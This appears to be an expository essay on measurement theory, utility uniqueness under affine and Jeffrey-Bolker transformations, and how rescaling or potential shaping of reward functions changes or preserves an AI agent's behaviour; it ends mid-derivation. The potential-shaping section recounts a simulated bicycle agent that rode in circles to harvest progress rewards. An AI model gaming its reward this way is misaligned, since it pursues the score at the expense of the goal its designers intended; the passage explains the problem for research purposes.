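# Which Transformations of an Objective Preserve What an AI System Values

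## What does it mean for a scale to be unique up to a transformation?

Measurement theory, which grew out of physics and psychology, is the study of whether numbers can represent things such as weights, temperatures, loudness and preferences, and how far the thing being represented determines which numbers to use. Both questions matter for artificial intelligence because engineers and researchers usually express an AI system's aims as numbers, such as points for actions, utilities for outcomes or scores for responses. Very different sets of numbers can describe the same preferences, and a small change to the numbers can lead to different behaviour.

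Suppose the temperature was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today. Today is "twice as hot" in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50 and 68 and their ratio is 1.36. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives the example of three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius, the readings are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.22, the rises are 10.55 and 11.11, and the ratio is again 0.95.

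Any conversion between Fahrenheit and Celsius has the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. In a ratio of differences, (x′ − y′)/(z′ − w′), subtraction removes b and division removes a, but b remains in a plain ratio x′/y′. Suppes and Zinnes argue that the choice of thermometer is arbitrary because otherwise some meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit was right and Celsius wrong, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

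### Existence and uniqueness

A *representation* assigns numbers to things so that the numbers mirror a relation among the things. If the relation is "is at least as heavy as", then f is a representation when, for any a and b, a is at least as heavy as b exactly if f(a) ≥ f(b). An *admissible transformation* changes the numbers in a way that gives another equally good representation of the same facts. Representations that can be turned into one another this way form a *uniqueness class*, and saying that a scale is "unique up to" some kind of transformation describes that class. A *meaningful statement* is one whose truth does not change under any admissible transformation.

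"Meaningful" has a narrower, technical sense here than in everyday use. A false statement can be meaningful. "It is 20 degrees Celsius" is clear English, but it describes the temperature relative to a unit and a zero that somebody chose.

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes name two fundamental problems for any kind of measurement. The existence problem is to show that facts of a certain sort have a numerical representation, and the uniqueness problem is to find how any two such representations are related. A theorem solves each problem, and for a simple ranking both proofs are short enough to fit in a paragraph.

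Suppose a person can compare any two answers in a finite set, judging one at least as good as the other or the two tied, and that her comparisons are transitive. Let f(x) be the number of answers, x included, that x is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so f(x) ≥ f(y). If x is not at least as good as y, then y is strictly better, and y's count includes everything in x's count plus y itself, so f(y) > f(x). So f represents her preferences, meaning that f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Any other representation g puts the answers in the same order as f, with the same ties, so some strictly increasing function turns f into g. Conversely, any strictly increasing function of f is also a representation, so f is unique up to a strictly increasing transformation. No representation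 exists if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity.

When a scale must represent more facts, fewer transformations preserve it. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace the standard example to the physicist Helmholtz in 1887. With a pan balance, one can compare two objects and also put two objects in the same pan. Helmholtz gave conditions under which there is a representation that gives heavier objects larger numbers and gives two objects together the sum of their separate numbers. If φ turns one such representation into another, it must preserve order and satisfy φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t). Hence φ(2s) = 2φ(s), φ(s/3) = φ(s)/3, and so on for every fraction. Because φ preserves order, the same rule must hold for irrational multiples, so φ(s) = rs for some positive r. Order alone would allow someone to renumber weights of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 100, but the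 sum rule forbids this because the two lighter objects together balance the heaviest.

### Stevens's scale types

The practice of classifying scales by their admissible transformations grew out of a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate its 19 members still disagreed, and one held that laws about the intensity of sensation were meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations meant. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that the right test was how the numbers could be changed and still serve their purpose, not whether sensations could be added. He distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes also list the difference scale, on which the unit is fixed but the zero can be chosen freely.

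| Scale | Admissible transformation | Meaningful | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (football shirts) | Any one-to-one change | "Shirts 7 and 12 belong to different players" | "Player 12 outranks player 7" |
| Ordinal (hardness of minerals) | Any strictly increasing change | "Quartz is harder than calcite" | "Quartz exceeds calcite by more than calcite exceeds talc" |
| Interval (Celsius, Fahrenheit) | ax + b, with a > 0 | "Today's rise was twice yesterday's" | "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" |
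| Difference (years counted from different eras) | x + b | "B happened 24 years after A" | "B's date is twice A's date" |
| Ratio (weight) | ax, with a > 0 | "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" | "Stendhal weighed 150" |

Counting would come after the last row of the table. If seven people are in a room, the only admissible transformation is to leave the 7 unchanged, and measurement theorists call this an absolute scale. Taking the logarithm of a ratio scale produces a difference scale, because log(kx) = log k + log x.

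The list is incomplete because some scales fall between ordinal and interval. Suppose a person ranks four outcomes and also ranks the six gaps between them by size. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 fit her rankings, and so do 1, 2, 5 and 15, because the gaps have the same order in both sets. Yet no transformation of the form ax + b turns one set into the other. Suppes and Zinnes call such a scale hyperordinal. They also note that with twenty or more items and no extreme gaps, the rankings leave little freedom beyond the choice of zero and unit, so the scale is an interval scale to within some error. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, starts from what researchers believe about their measurements and also concludes that the choice between ordinal and interval is too coarse.

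Suppes and Zinnes thought that a measurer cannot simply declare which type of scale she has, because a bare list of numbers has no scale type. The numbers 1, 2, 3 might be shirt labels, places in a race or kilograms. Suppes and Zinnes therefore define a scale as three things together: a set of objects with relations among them, a system of numbers with its own relations, and the map from the objects to the numbers. Once all three are stated, the uniqueness class is settled by proof and does not depend on the experimenter's "whims and fancies".

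We still have to choose which numerical relation represents which fact. For example, we could represent putting two weights in one pan by multiplication instead of addition, replacing the additive scale f with h = e^f. The admissible transformations are then powers, h^k, and it is no longer meaningful to say that one weight's number is double another's. But one object still balances two copies of the other, which we now write as h(a) = h(b)². Convention therefore affects which sentences about the numbers are meaningful, but not the facts about the weights. Similarly, convention alone can't give us an interval scale of an agent's preferences. That requires more information than a ranking, and choices among gambles supply it if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

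### Why so few types occur

Stevens gave no argument for why these types should keep turning up rather than dozens of others. Narens found one in *On the Scales of Measurement* (1981) by looking at the symmetries of the thing measured. A symmetry is a way of moving every object to another object's place while keeping all the relations intact. For example, replacing each rod with one twice as long is a symmetry of length, since it preserves every comparison and every end-to-end joining.

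Two numbers describe such a collection of symmetries. The first is how many points the symmetries can send to any chosen positions, as long as the points stay in order. The second is how many points one must track to know where a symmetry sends all the others. For length, both numbers are one, because some symmetry carries any rod to any other, and where it sends one rod determines where it sends the rest. For temperature, both are two, which is why a thermometer maker needs two reference points, such as freezing and boiling water. Narens proved that when a structure fills the whole real line (or its positive half) and the two numbers are equal and finite, they are at most two. The structure has a ratio scale if they are one and an interval scale if they are two. If they are zero, the only symmetry is the identity, as with an absolute scale. The obvious candidate for three, (ax + b)/(cx +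 d), goes to infinity at x = −d/c and so does not preserve order.

Narens and Luce report a later result by Alper for scales where the number of points one can move at will differs from the number needed to determine the rest. If the first count is at least one and the second is finite, only one further type of scale exists. Its zero can be chosen freely, but its unit can change only by powers of some fixed factor. A difference scale also fits this classification, because exponentiating its values gives a ratio scale. On an ordinal scale, both counts are infinite.

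These results require a good deal of symmetry, which probability lacks because the certain event is unlike every other event, so no symmetry can map it to another. The results are also difficult to apply to reward functions, because some harmless changes alter each number based on where in the environment it belongs rather than on its size, so no single function on the real line describes them.

### Football numbers

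Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics suited to their scale type. For example, the median item in a set stays the median under any increasing transformation, but the item at the mean stays at the mean only under linear ones. Williams (2021) writes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most psychologists still learn the scale types together with these rules. Statisticians have opposed the rules from early on.

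Critics of the rule that a scale's type limits which statistics can be used often cite a two-page story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), in which a supposedly forbidden calculation gives a sensible result. A professor sells shirt numbers from a machine to a university's football teams, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the average of the freshmen's numbers with the average of the whole stock and finds that so low an average would be very unlikely by chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from. After drawing many samples himself, the professor concludes that somebody tampered with the machine.

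The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, and that software which requires the user to declare it in advance will keep the user from finding things. They give a true example from a reception where the organisers handed out numbered tickets in order of arrival and then drew 126 as the winning number. One guest compared 126 with her own ticket, using it as a label, and then doubted that 126 people were present, using it as a count. One of the two statisticians, who held ticket 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, using it as a rank.

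*A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) gives what seems to be the right answer to Lord. The statistician's conclusion is about the machine and has no consequences for the players' identities. The numbers are nominal when used as labels for players, but their average lies on an interval scale when used as evidence of how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, and his test is appropriate for that scale. The same reasoning applies to the raffle. Each reading of 126 relies on a different fact, and reading it as a count is legitimate only because the organisers gave out the tickets consecutively from 1.

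On this understanding, a scale's type limits the conclusions we can draw, not the calculations we can do. Suppose graders mark two answers from system A at 1 and 5, and two from system B at 2 and 3, on a rubric that fixes only the order of quality. The averages are 3 for A and 2.5 for B. Now respace the marks 1, 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps the order. A still averages 3, but B averages 4.25. Computing the averages was fine, but the conclusion that A is better on average depended on the spacing of the marks, which the rubric doesn't fix. Stevens saw no good purpose in outlawing such calculations and asked for caution "especially with the conclusions we draw". Velleman and Wilkinson similarly recommend that an analyst who has reached a conclusion check whether the scale it requires is plausible.

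Velleman and Wilkinson repeat a complaint by the statistician John Tukey: an instrument with small calibration errors does not strictly yield an interval scale, but treating its readings as only ranks discards most of the information in them. Tukey was surely right about instruments. Whether the same is true of preferences depends on how large the errors are, which we would need evidence to determine.

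### Objectives of AI systems

AI research has used little of this theory. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls current evaluation a "wild-west" of results that nobody can compare, and proposes that researchers explicitly state the empirical system, the numerical system and the map between them whenever they make a measurement claim. He treats a leaderboard as ordinal, a capability score from a statistical model of test items as at best interval, and training time or energy use as ratio. The paper proposes a research programme and proves no theorems. Perrier also concedes that capability may have no single scale, since one system can beat another on some tasks and lose on others.

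We need a few more terms to describe objectives, which a small example can illustrate. An AI assistant has just received a question. It can answer at once, or look the matter up and then answer. The situations it can be in, "asked" and "informed", are *states*, and the things it can do in them are *actions*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. In this example, the reward is 1 for answering at once, 0 for looking the matter up, and 3 for answering once informed. Either answer ends the episode.

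The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along one course of events:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.5, answering at once has a return of 1 and looking things up first has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An assistant that looks things up 80% of the time has an expected return of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, is to always look things up.

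A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes instead of steps. Suppose the utility is 0 for no answer, 1 for a quick answer and 1.5 for a checked answer. An agent that maximises expected utility is then indifferent between a certain quick answer and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a checked answer and a one-third chance of no answer, because the gamble's expected utility is 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

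A *reward model* is a learned function that scores an AI system's responses, and developers usually fit it to comparisons between responses. Suppose people prefer the checked answer to the quick one three times in four. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model of paired comparisons, which Suppes and Zinnes discuss, each item has a strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Strengths of 3 and 1 fit the data, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and 30 and 10 fit equally well. Reward models commonly output the natural logarithm of the strength, which is 1.10 and 0 for strengths of 3 and 1.

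If we now subtract 2 from everything, the agent with the utility function makes the same choices among gambles as before, since the quick answer and the gamble are both worth −1. The comparison probability stays at 0.75 because the difference between the two scores has not changed. But the optimal policy flips to answering at once, which now has a return of −1. Looking up first has a return of −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, because the 2 is subtracted at both steps of the longer route. Doubling everything instead leaves the choices among gambles and the optimal policy unchanged, but moves the comparison probability from 0.75 to 0.9.

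A claim that two objectives express "the same values" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what stays the same, whether choices among gambles, optimal policies or comparison probabilities. Each of these has its own admissible transformations.

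## How much do the numbers in a utility function mean?

How much the numbers in a utility function mean depends on which preferences they represent. If an agent's choices are all among guaranteed outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters. Choices among gambles constrain the numbers much more. Since the 1940s, economists and philosophers have argued over whether those numbers also measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

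### Certain outcomes

A complete and transitive ranking of outcomes fixes utility only up to a strictly increasing transformation, because any such transformation leaves the ranking unchanged. Economists call utility on such a scale *ordinal*. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace the success of ordinal utility to Vilfredo Pareto and his followers, who found in the early twentieth century that they could derive the theory of consumer demand from each consumer's ranking of baskets of goods. Earlier economists had assumed that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. That assumption compares differences in utility, so it has no meaning on an ordinal scale.

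An ordinal scale carries a little information about differences. If a is better than b and b is better than c, the gap between a and c exceeds the gap between a and b under every increasing transformation, because the larger gap contains the smaller. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) examines how much information about differences a ranking provides. Four options have 24 possible strict rankings. In 16 of them, the ranking alone determines whether u(a) − u(b) is greater than u(c) − u(d), either because one difference is positive and the other negative or because one gap lies inside the other. In the other 8, the gaps overlap or lie side by side, and either one can be larger depending on which numbers are chosen to represent the ranking.

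Changing the spacing between utilities can change which of two coin tosses has the higher average utility, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. So we can't work out from a ranking of outcomes which coin toss the agent would take, and have to ask about the coin tosses themselves.

### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this in 1944. Their agent has preferences among gambles with known probabilities, and the prize in a gamble may be another gamble. The preferences must satisfy four axioms:

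- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. An agent that cannot compare some outcomes violates this.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.

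People would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses this example to answer people who reject continuity because they think they would never risk death for $10.

The theorem is that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function u, and that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, au + b with a > 0. The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes and the agent is not indifferent among all of them. For each outcome x, consider a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and let p(x) be the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and x. Continuity guarantees that p(x) exists. Independence implies that the agent always prefers a higher probability of the best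 outcome, so p(x) is unique. The best outcome has p = 1 and the worst has p = 0.

Now take a gamble that gives x with probability q and y otherwise. By independence, we can replace x and y with their matching gambles, and the result is neither better nor worse than the original gamble. The agent then has a q·p(x) + (1 − q)·p(y) chance of the best outcome and otherwise gets the worst. That chance is the expected value of p. The same substitution works for any gamble, so the agent ranks all gambles by their expected p, and p is therefore a utility function of the required kind.

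For uniqueness, let v be any other function whose expected value ranks the gambles correctly. Since x is exactly as good as its matching gamble,

v(x) = p(x)·v(best) + (1 − p(x))·v(worst) = v(worst) + [v(best) − v(worst)]·p(x).

So v has the form ap + b, where a = v(best) − v(worst) is positive. Conversely, the expected value of ap + b is a times the expected value of p, plus b, so every such function ranks the gambles in the same order as p.

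The proof does not need a best and a worst outcome. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, starts from any two options where the agent prefers one to the other, and also covers options that are better or worse than both. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A utility of 0.75 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore means that the agent is indifferent between getting the outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. The table gives her utilities in three versions and adds a second gamble, with a 60% chance of Cardiff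 and a 40% chance of Amsterdam.

| Version | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected value of the 60% gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| u² | 0 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose u assigns 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. An agent that maximises the expected value of either u or 4u + 1 prefers Bangkok to a gamble with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Both functions also make the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff, since 0.75/0.25 = 3 and (4 − 1)/(5 − 4) = 3. This ratio equals the odds of getting Cardiff in the gamble that the agent values equally with Bangkok, which has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Squaring u keeps the three cities in order, so u² would also serve as an ordinal utility. But an agent that maximised the expected value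 of u² would choose the 60% gamble over Bangkok, because the gamble's expected value would be 0.6 and Bangkok's value would be only 0.5625.

Adding a constant to a utility function leaves choices unchanged only if we add it to every outcome, including getting nothing. The online post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4, beats vanilla. If we add 4 to every outcome, vanilla is worth 7 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, so the gamble still wins. If we add 4 to the two flavours but leave "no ice cream" at 0, the gamble comes to only 6 and vanilla wrongly appears better. The sign of an outcome's utility is therefore a convention unless some further fact fixes the zero. This also applies to utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices.

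### Probabilities that come from the agent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In most real decisions the agent has to supply them from its own beliefs, so an observer has to infer both its beliefs and its utilities from its preferences. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if the preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities, again, up to a positive affine transformation.

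Savage's result requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and some of these are absurd. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", some option on the list must produce it when the weather is cold. In the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the agent instead ranks propositions such as "it will rain tomorrow", and each proposition keeps the probability that the agent actually gives it. When A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities weighted by their probabilities P:

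u(A or B) = [P(A)u(A) + P(B)u(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms for this theory. His paper *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) interprets the existence theorem and restates the uniqueness theorem. The uniqueness class is larger than Savage's and includes changes to the probabilities as well as the utilities.

Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, cloudy or sunny, and Ann and Bea care about nothing else. Ann thinks rain and sun are equally likely and, compared with cloud, dislikes rain as much as she likes sun. Bea thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, but she dislikes rain three times as much as she likes sun.

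| Proposition | Ann's probability | Ann's utility | Bea's probability | Bea's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Rain or cloud | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Cloud | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rain or sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloud or sun | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Sun | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

Ann and Bea rank all these propositions in the same order, with the same tie. (Bolker's axioms also require that every proposition can be divided further, which we can arrange by adding coin tosses that neither cares about.) But on Ann's scale the step from rain to cloud equals the step from cloud to sun, while on Bea's the first step is three times the second. Ratios of differences are therefore not meaningful here, although they are for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

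Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the full class. Two pairs of probabilities and utilities represent the same preferences exactly when

u′ = (au + b)/(cu + d) and P′ = (cu + d)P,

for constants that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which makes u′ increase with u. Second, cu + d must be positive for every proposition that the agent ranks, so that no probability falls to zero or below. Third, cu + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that its probability remains 1. Bea's numbers come from Ann's with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The transformation works because probabilities add up across incompatible propositions, and so do products of probability and utility. Any fixed mixture of the two therefore adds up in the same way.

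A gamble with set probabilities would distinguish Ann from Bea. Given a choice between certain cloud and a coin toss between rain and sun, Ann would be indifferent, while Bea would choose cloud because the toss is worth ½(−2) + ½(2/3) = −2/3 to her. But as Broome notes, a coin toss can't decide the weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that agents need not imagine such gambles, but without them, preferences determine utilities less precisely.

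Only the affine transformations remain when utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Ann's utilities run from −1 to 1, so with d = 1 the second condition allows any c strictly between −1 and 1. If they ran from −10 to 10, c would have to be strictly between −0.1 and 0.1. With no limit in either direction, c must be 0. The third condition then makes d equal to 1, so u′ = au + b and the probabilities do not change.

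A utility function that is unbounded in only one direction does not have this effect, and its unboundedness may be an artefact of the scale. Suppose an agent's utilities get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and the certain proposition has utility 0. If we set a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = −1, then 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.99 becomes 99, so the new utilities have no upper bound even though they represent the same preferences. Broome concludes that unbounded utility need not imply that anything is extremely desirable.

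There are other ways to restore uniqueness. James Joyce adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable, and Richard Bradley extends the ranking to conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B". Both approaches make the probabilities unique and the utilities unique up to a positive affine transformation. Joyce's works because, according to Steele and Stefánsson's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2020), two different probability functions on a domain of this kind must disagree somewhere about which of two propositions is more likely. Ann and Bea disagree about whether rain or sun is more likely, so asking each of them that question would distinguish them.

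### Ranking the differences

A different way to get beyond ordinal utility is to ask the agent directly whether she prefers w to x more than she prefers y to z. Pareto raised the possibility but dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt proved one of the first theorems about them. A utility function represents the agent's answers if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z) exactly when she prefers w to x at least as much as she prefers y to z.

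In *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, Köbberling (2006) gives simpler and more general conditions for such a function than earlier authors had. The comparisons must be complete and transitive, and they must stay consistent when steps are combined. If the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c, and the step from e to b is at least as large as the step from f to d, then the step from e to a must be at least as large as the step from f to c. There must also be enough options to match one gap against another. Without this last condition, the scale may be only hyperordinal, as it was for the four outcomes with ranked gaps.

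If every gap between outcomes has a midpoint, the utility function is fixed once we choose numbers for the worst and best outcomes. If these are 0 and 1, the outcome that divides the gap between them equally must get 1/2, and the midpoints of the two halves must get 1/4 and 3/4. Repeated halving places every outcome as precisely as we like. The result is an interval scale, derived without any gambles.

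Both this scale and the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale are interval scales only if we keep to one formula for representing the preferences. Baccelli and Mongin call this *relative* cardinality. As with the weights, we could replace u with e^u and compare ratios instead of differences. With gambles, squaring the traveller's utilities before averaging reversed her choice, but squaring the expected utilities afterwards leaves her original choice unchanged, because 0.75² is still more than 0.6². Some participants in the post-war debate therefore concluded that expected utility was only ordinal, but they overlooked how much the expected-utility formula restricts the numbers on outcomes.

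Many economists thought that only introspection could reveal preference differences, since a choice shows only which option a person ranks higher. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet disagreed in 1955. They imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and must choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she prefers. They also suggested asking how much she would pay, or how much work she would do, for each trade, but the payment method assumes that she values money the same way whatever appliances she has.

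Baccelli and Mongin think the trading method is sound. A trade for the worse is awkward because nobody would make one willingly, but the experimenter can either require a choice or ask about the reverse trade and infer the answer. They think such questions are no stranger than asking people about numerical probabilities. As of 1965, Suppes and Duncan Luce knew of no experiment that had used the trading or payment methods.

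### Do expected utilities measure strength of preference?

Gambles seem to provide the same information more easily. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). Many took this to show that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. On that reading, the traveller's preference for Bangkok over Amsterdam is three times as strong as her preference for Cardiff over Bangkok.

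Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried to measure utility differences this way in 1957. They needed an event that people would treat as exactly as likely to happen as not. This was harder to find than they expected, because their subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die showed an odd or even number. The experimenters eventually used a die engraved with two meaningless syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, and offered bets of a few cents. They obtained utility functions for some subjects, but the data were inconclusive about whether people maximise expected utility.

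Luce and Howard Raiffa described a deeper problem in 1957, one that clean data would not have solved. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences among gambles, not how much more an agent prefers one thing to another. The inequality above is correct as algebra, but the axioms don't justify reading its right-hand side as a measure of strength of preference. The differences could simply reflect the agent's attitude to risk.

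Suppose the traveller feels that Bangkok is 0.5625 of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff in strength of preference, as comparisons of trades would reveal, but she is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected square root of these strengths. The square root of 0.5625 is 0.75, so she makes exactly the choices we started with. Another traveller might feel that Bangkok is 0.75 of the way up and not be cautious about risk. No choice among gambles could distinguish the two. The squared numbers would accurately measure how strongly the first traveller feels, even though they failed to predict her choices.

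We need an axiom that involves both scales to connect them. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two scales to agree up to a positive affine transformation. One simple axiom with this effect is that whenever a person prefers w to x exactly as much as x to z, she is indifferent between x for certain and an even chance of w or z. Let v be her strength scale and u her expected-utility scale. Both rank outcomes the same way, so u = φ(v) for some increasing function φ. The axiom then requires φ((s + t)/2) = [φ(s) + φ(t)]/2 for all strengths s and t. If v takes every value in an interval, the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines, so u = av + b.

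The question is then whether a rational agent must satisfy such an axiom. The cautious traveller does not, because an outcome halfway up her strength scale has an expected-utility number of about 0.71, so she would take it over an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. She still satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it is hard to see what mistake she is making.

A defender of the axiom could reply that we have described her outcomes too coarsely. If she would hate to end up in Amsterdam after turning down a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, then "Amsterdam after a gamble" is a worse outcome than "Amsterdam", and her caution is a feeling about outcomes. Decision theorists respond similarly to the Allais paradox. In one version there are 100 tickets, and many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Yet they also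 prefer a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34. The first preference implies 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies the reverse inequality, so no expected-utility function fits both. If winning nothing after refusing a guaranteed $2,400 counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, the contradiction disappears.

This redescription creates two problems, however. The theorem requires preferences among all gambles on the listed outcomes, including one that gives "Amsterdam after a gamble" for certain, which makes no sense. And if we may add regret or anxiety to an outcome whenever the two scales disagree, the axiom no longer rules anything out. The objection therefore seems right about gambles taken alone, and we should test whether the scales agree by also collecting comparisons of differences.

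The dispute matters most in ethics, because the economist John Harsanyi used expected utilities to argue for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusions require cardinal utility, and John Weymark made the objection precise. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) examines two replies that draw on measurement theory. In the first, Broome and Mathias Risse correctly identify a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark had ignored, but the paper finds that this feature gives no compelling ethical reason to treat utility as cardinal. The second, from Broome alone, relies on a strength-of-preference relation in addition to the expected-utility axioms.

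## Which changes to a reward function leave an agent's behaviour unchanged?

A reward function scores single steps, but the agent chooses according to the total reward, called the return. The return therefore plays the role of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. We can't transform individual rewards as freely as ordinal utilities, but we can often move reward from one step to another without affecting any choice.

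### Rewards are summed

Suppose one route gives rewards of 3 and then 0, another gives 2 and then 2, and there is no discounting. The totals are 3 and 4, so the agent takes the second route. Squaring every reward keeps 0, 2 and 3 in the same order, but the totals become 9 and 8, so the agent now takes the first route. If we square the totals instead, they become 9 and 16, and the agent still takes the second route. An increasing transformation therefore preserves the agent's choice when we apply it to each route's total, at least when outcomes are certain, but it can change the choice when we apply it to each reward.

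Adding a constant to every reward can also change behaviour, as it did when subtracting 2 made the assistant answer without looking anything up. But multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every return by that number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a much larger class of changes, now known as potential shaping, also preserves which policies are optimal.

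### Potential shaping

The question came from a practical problem. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for heading towards the goal, but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

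Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. If we add 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of 1 each time, so without discounting the agent gets more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

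We can fix this by subtracting as much for moving away as we add for moving closer. Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and we add the change in potential to the reward for each move. A step forward still gives 2, but a step back now gives −4, so going forward and back gives a total of −2, the same as before we added anything.

With a discount γ, potential shaping changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

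R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of states. The effect on the return of a course of events that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second term subtracts the same amount. The second term adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so

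G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

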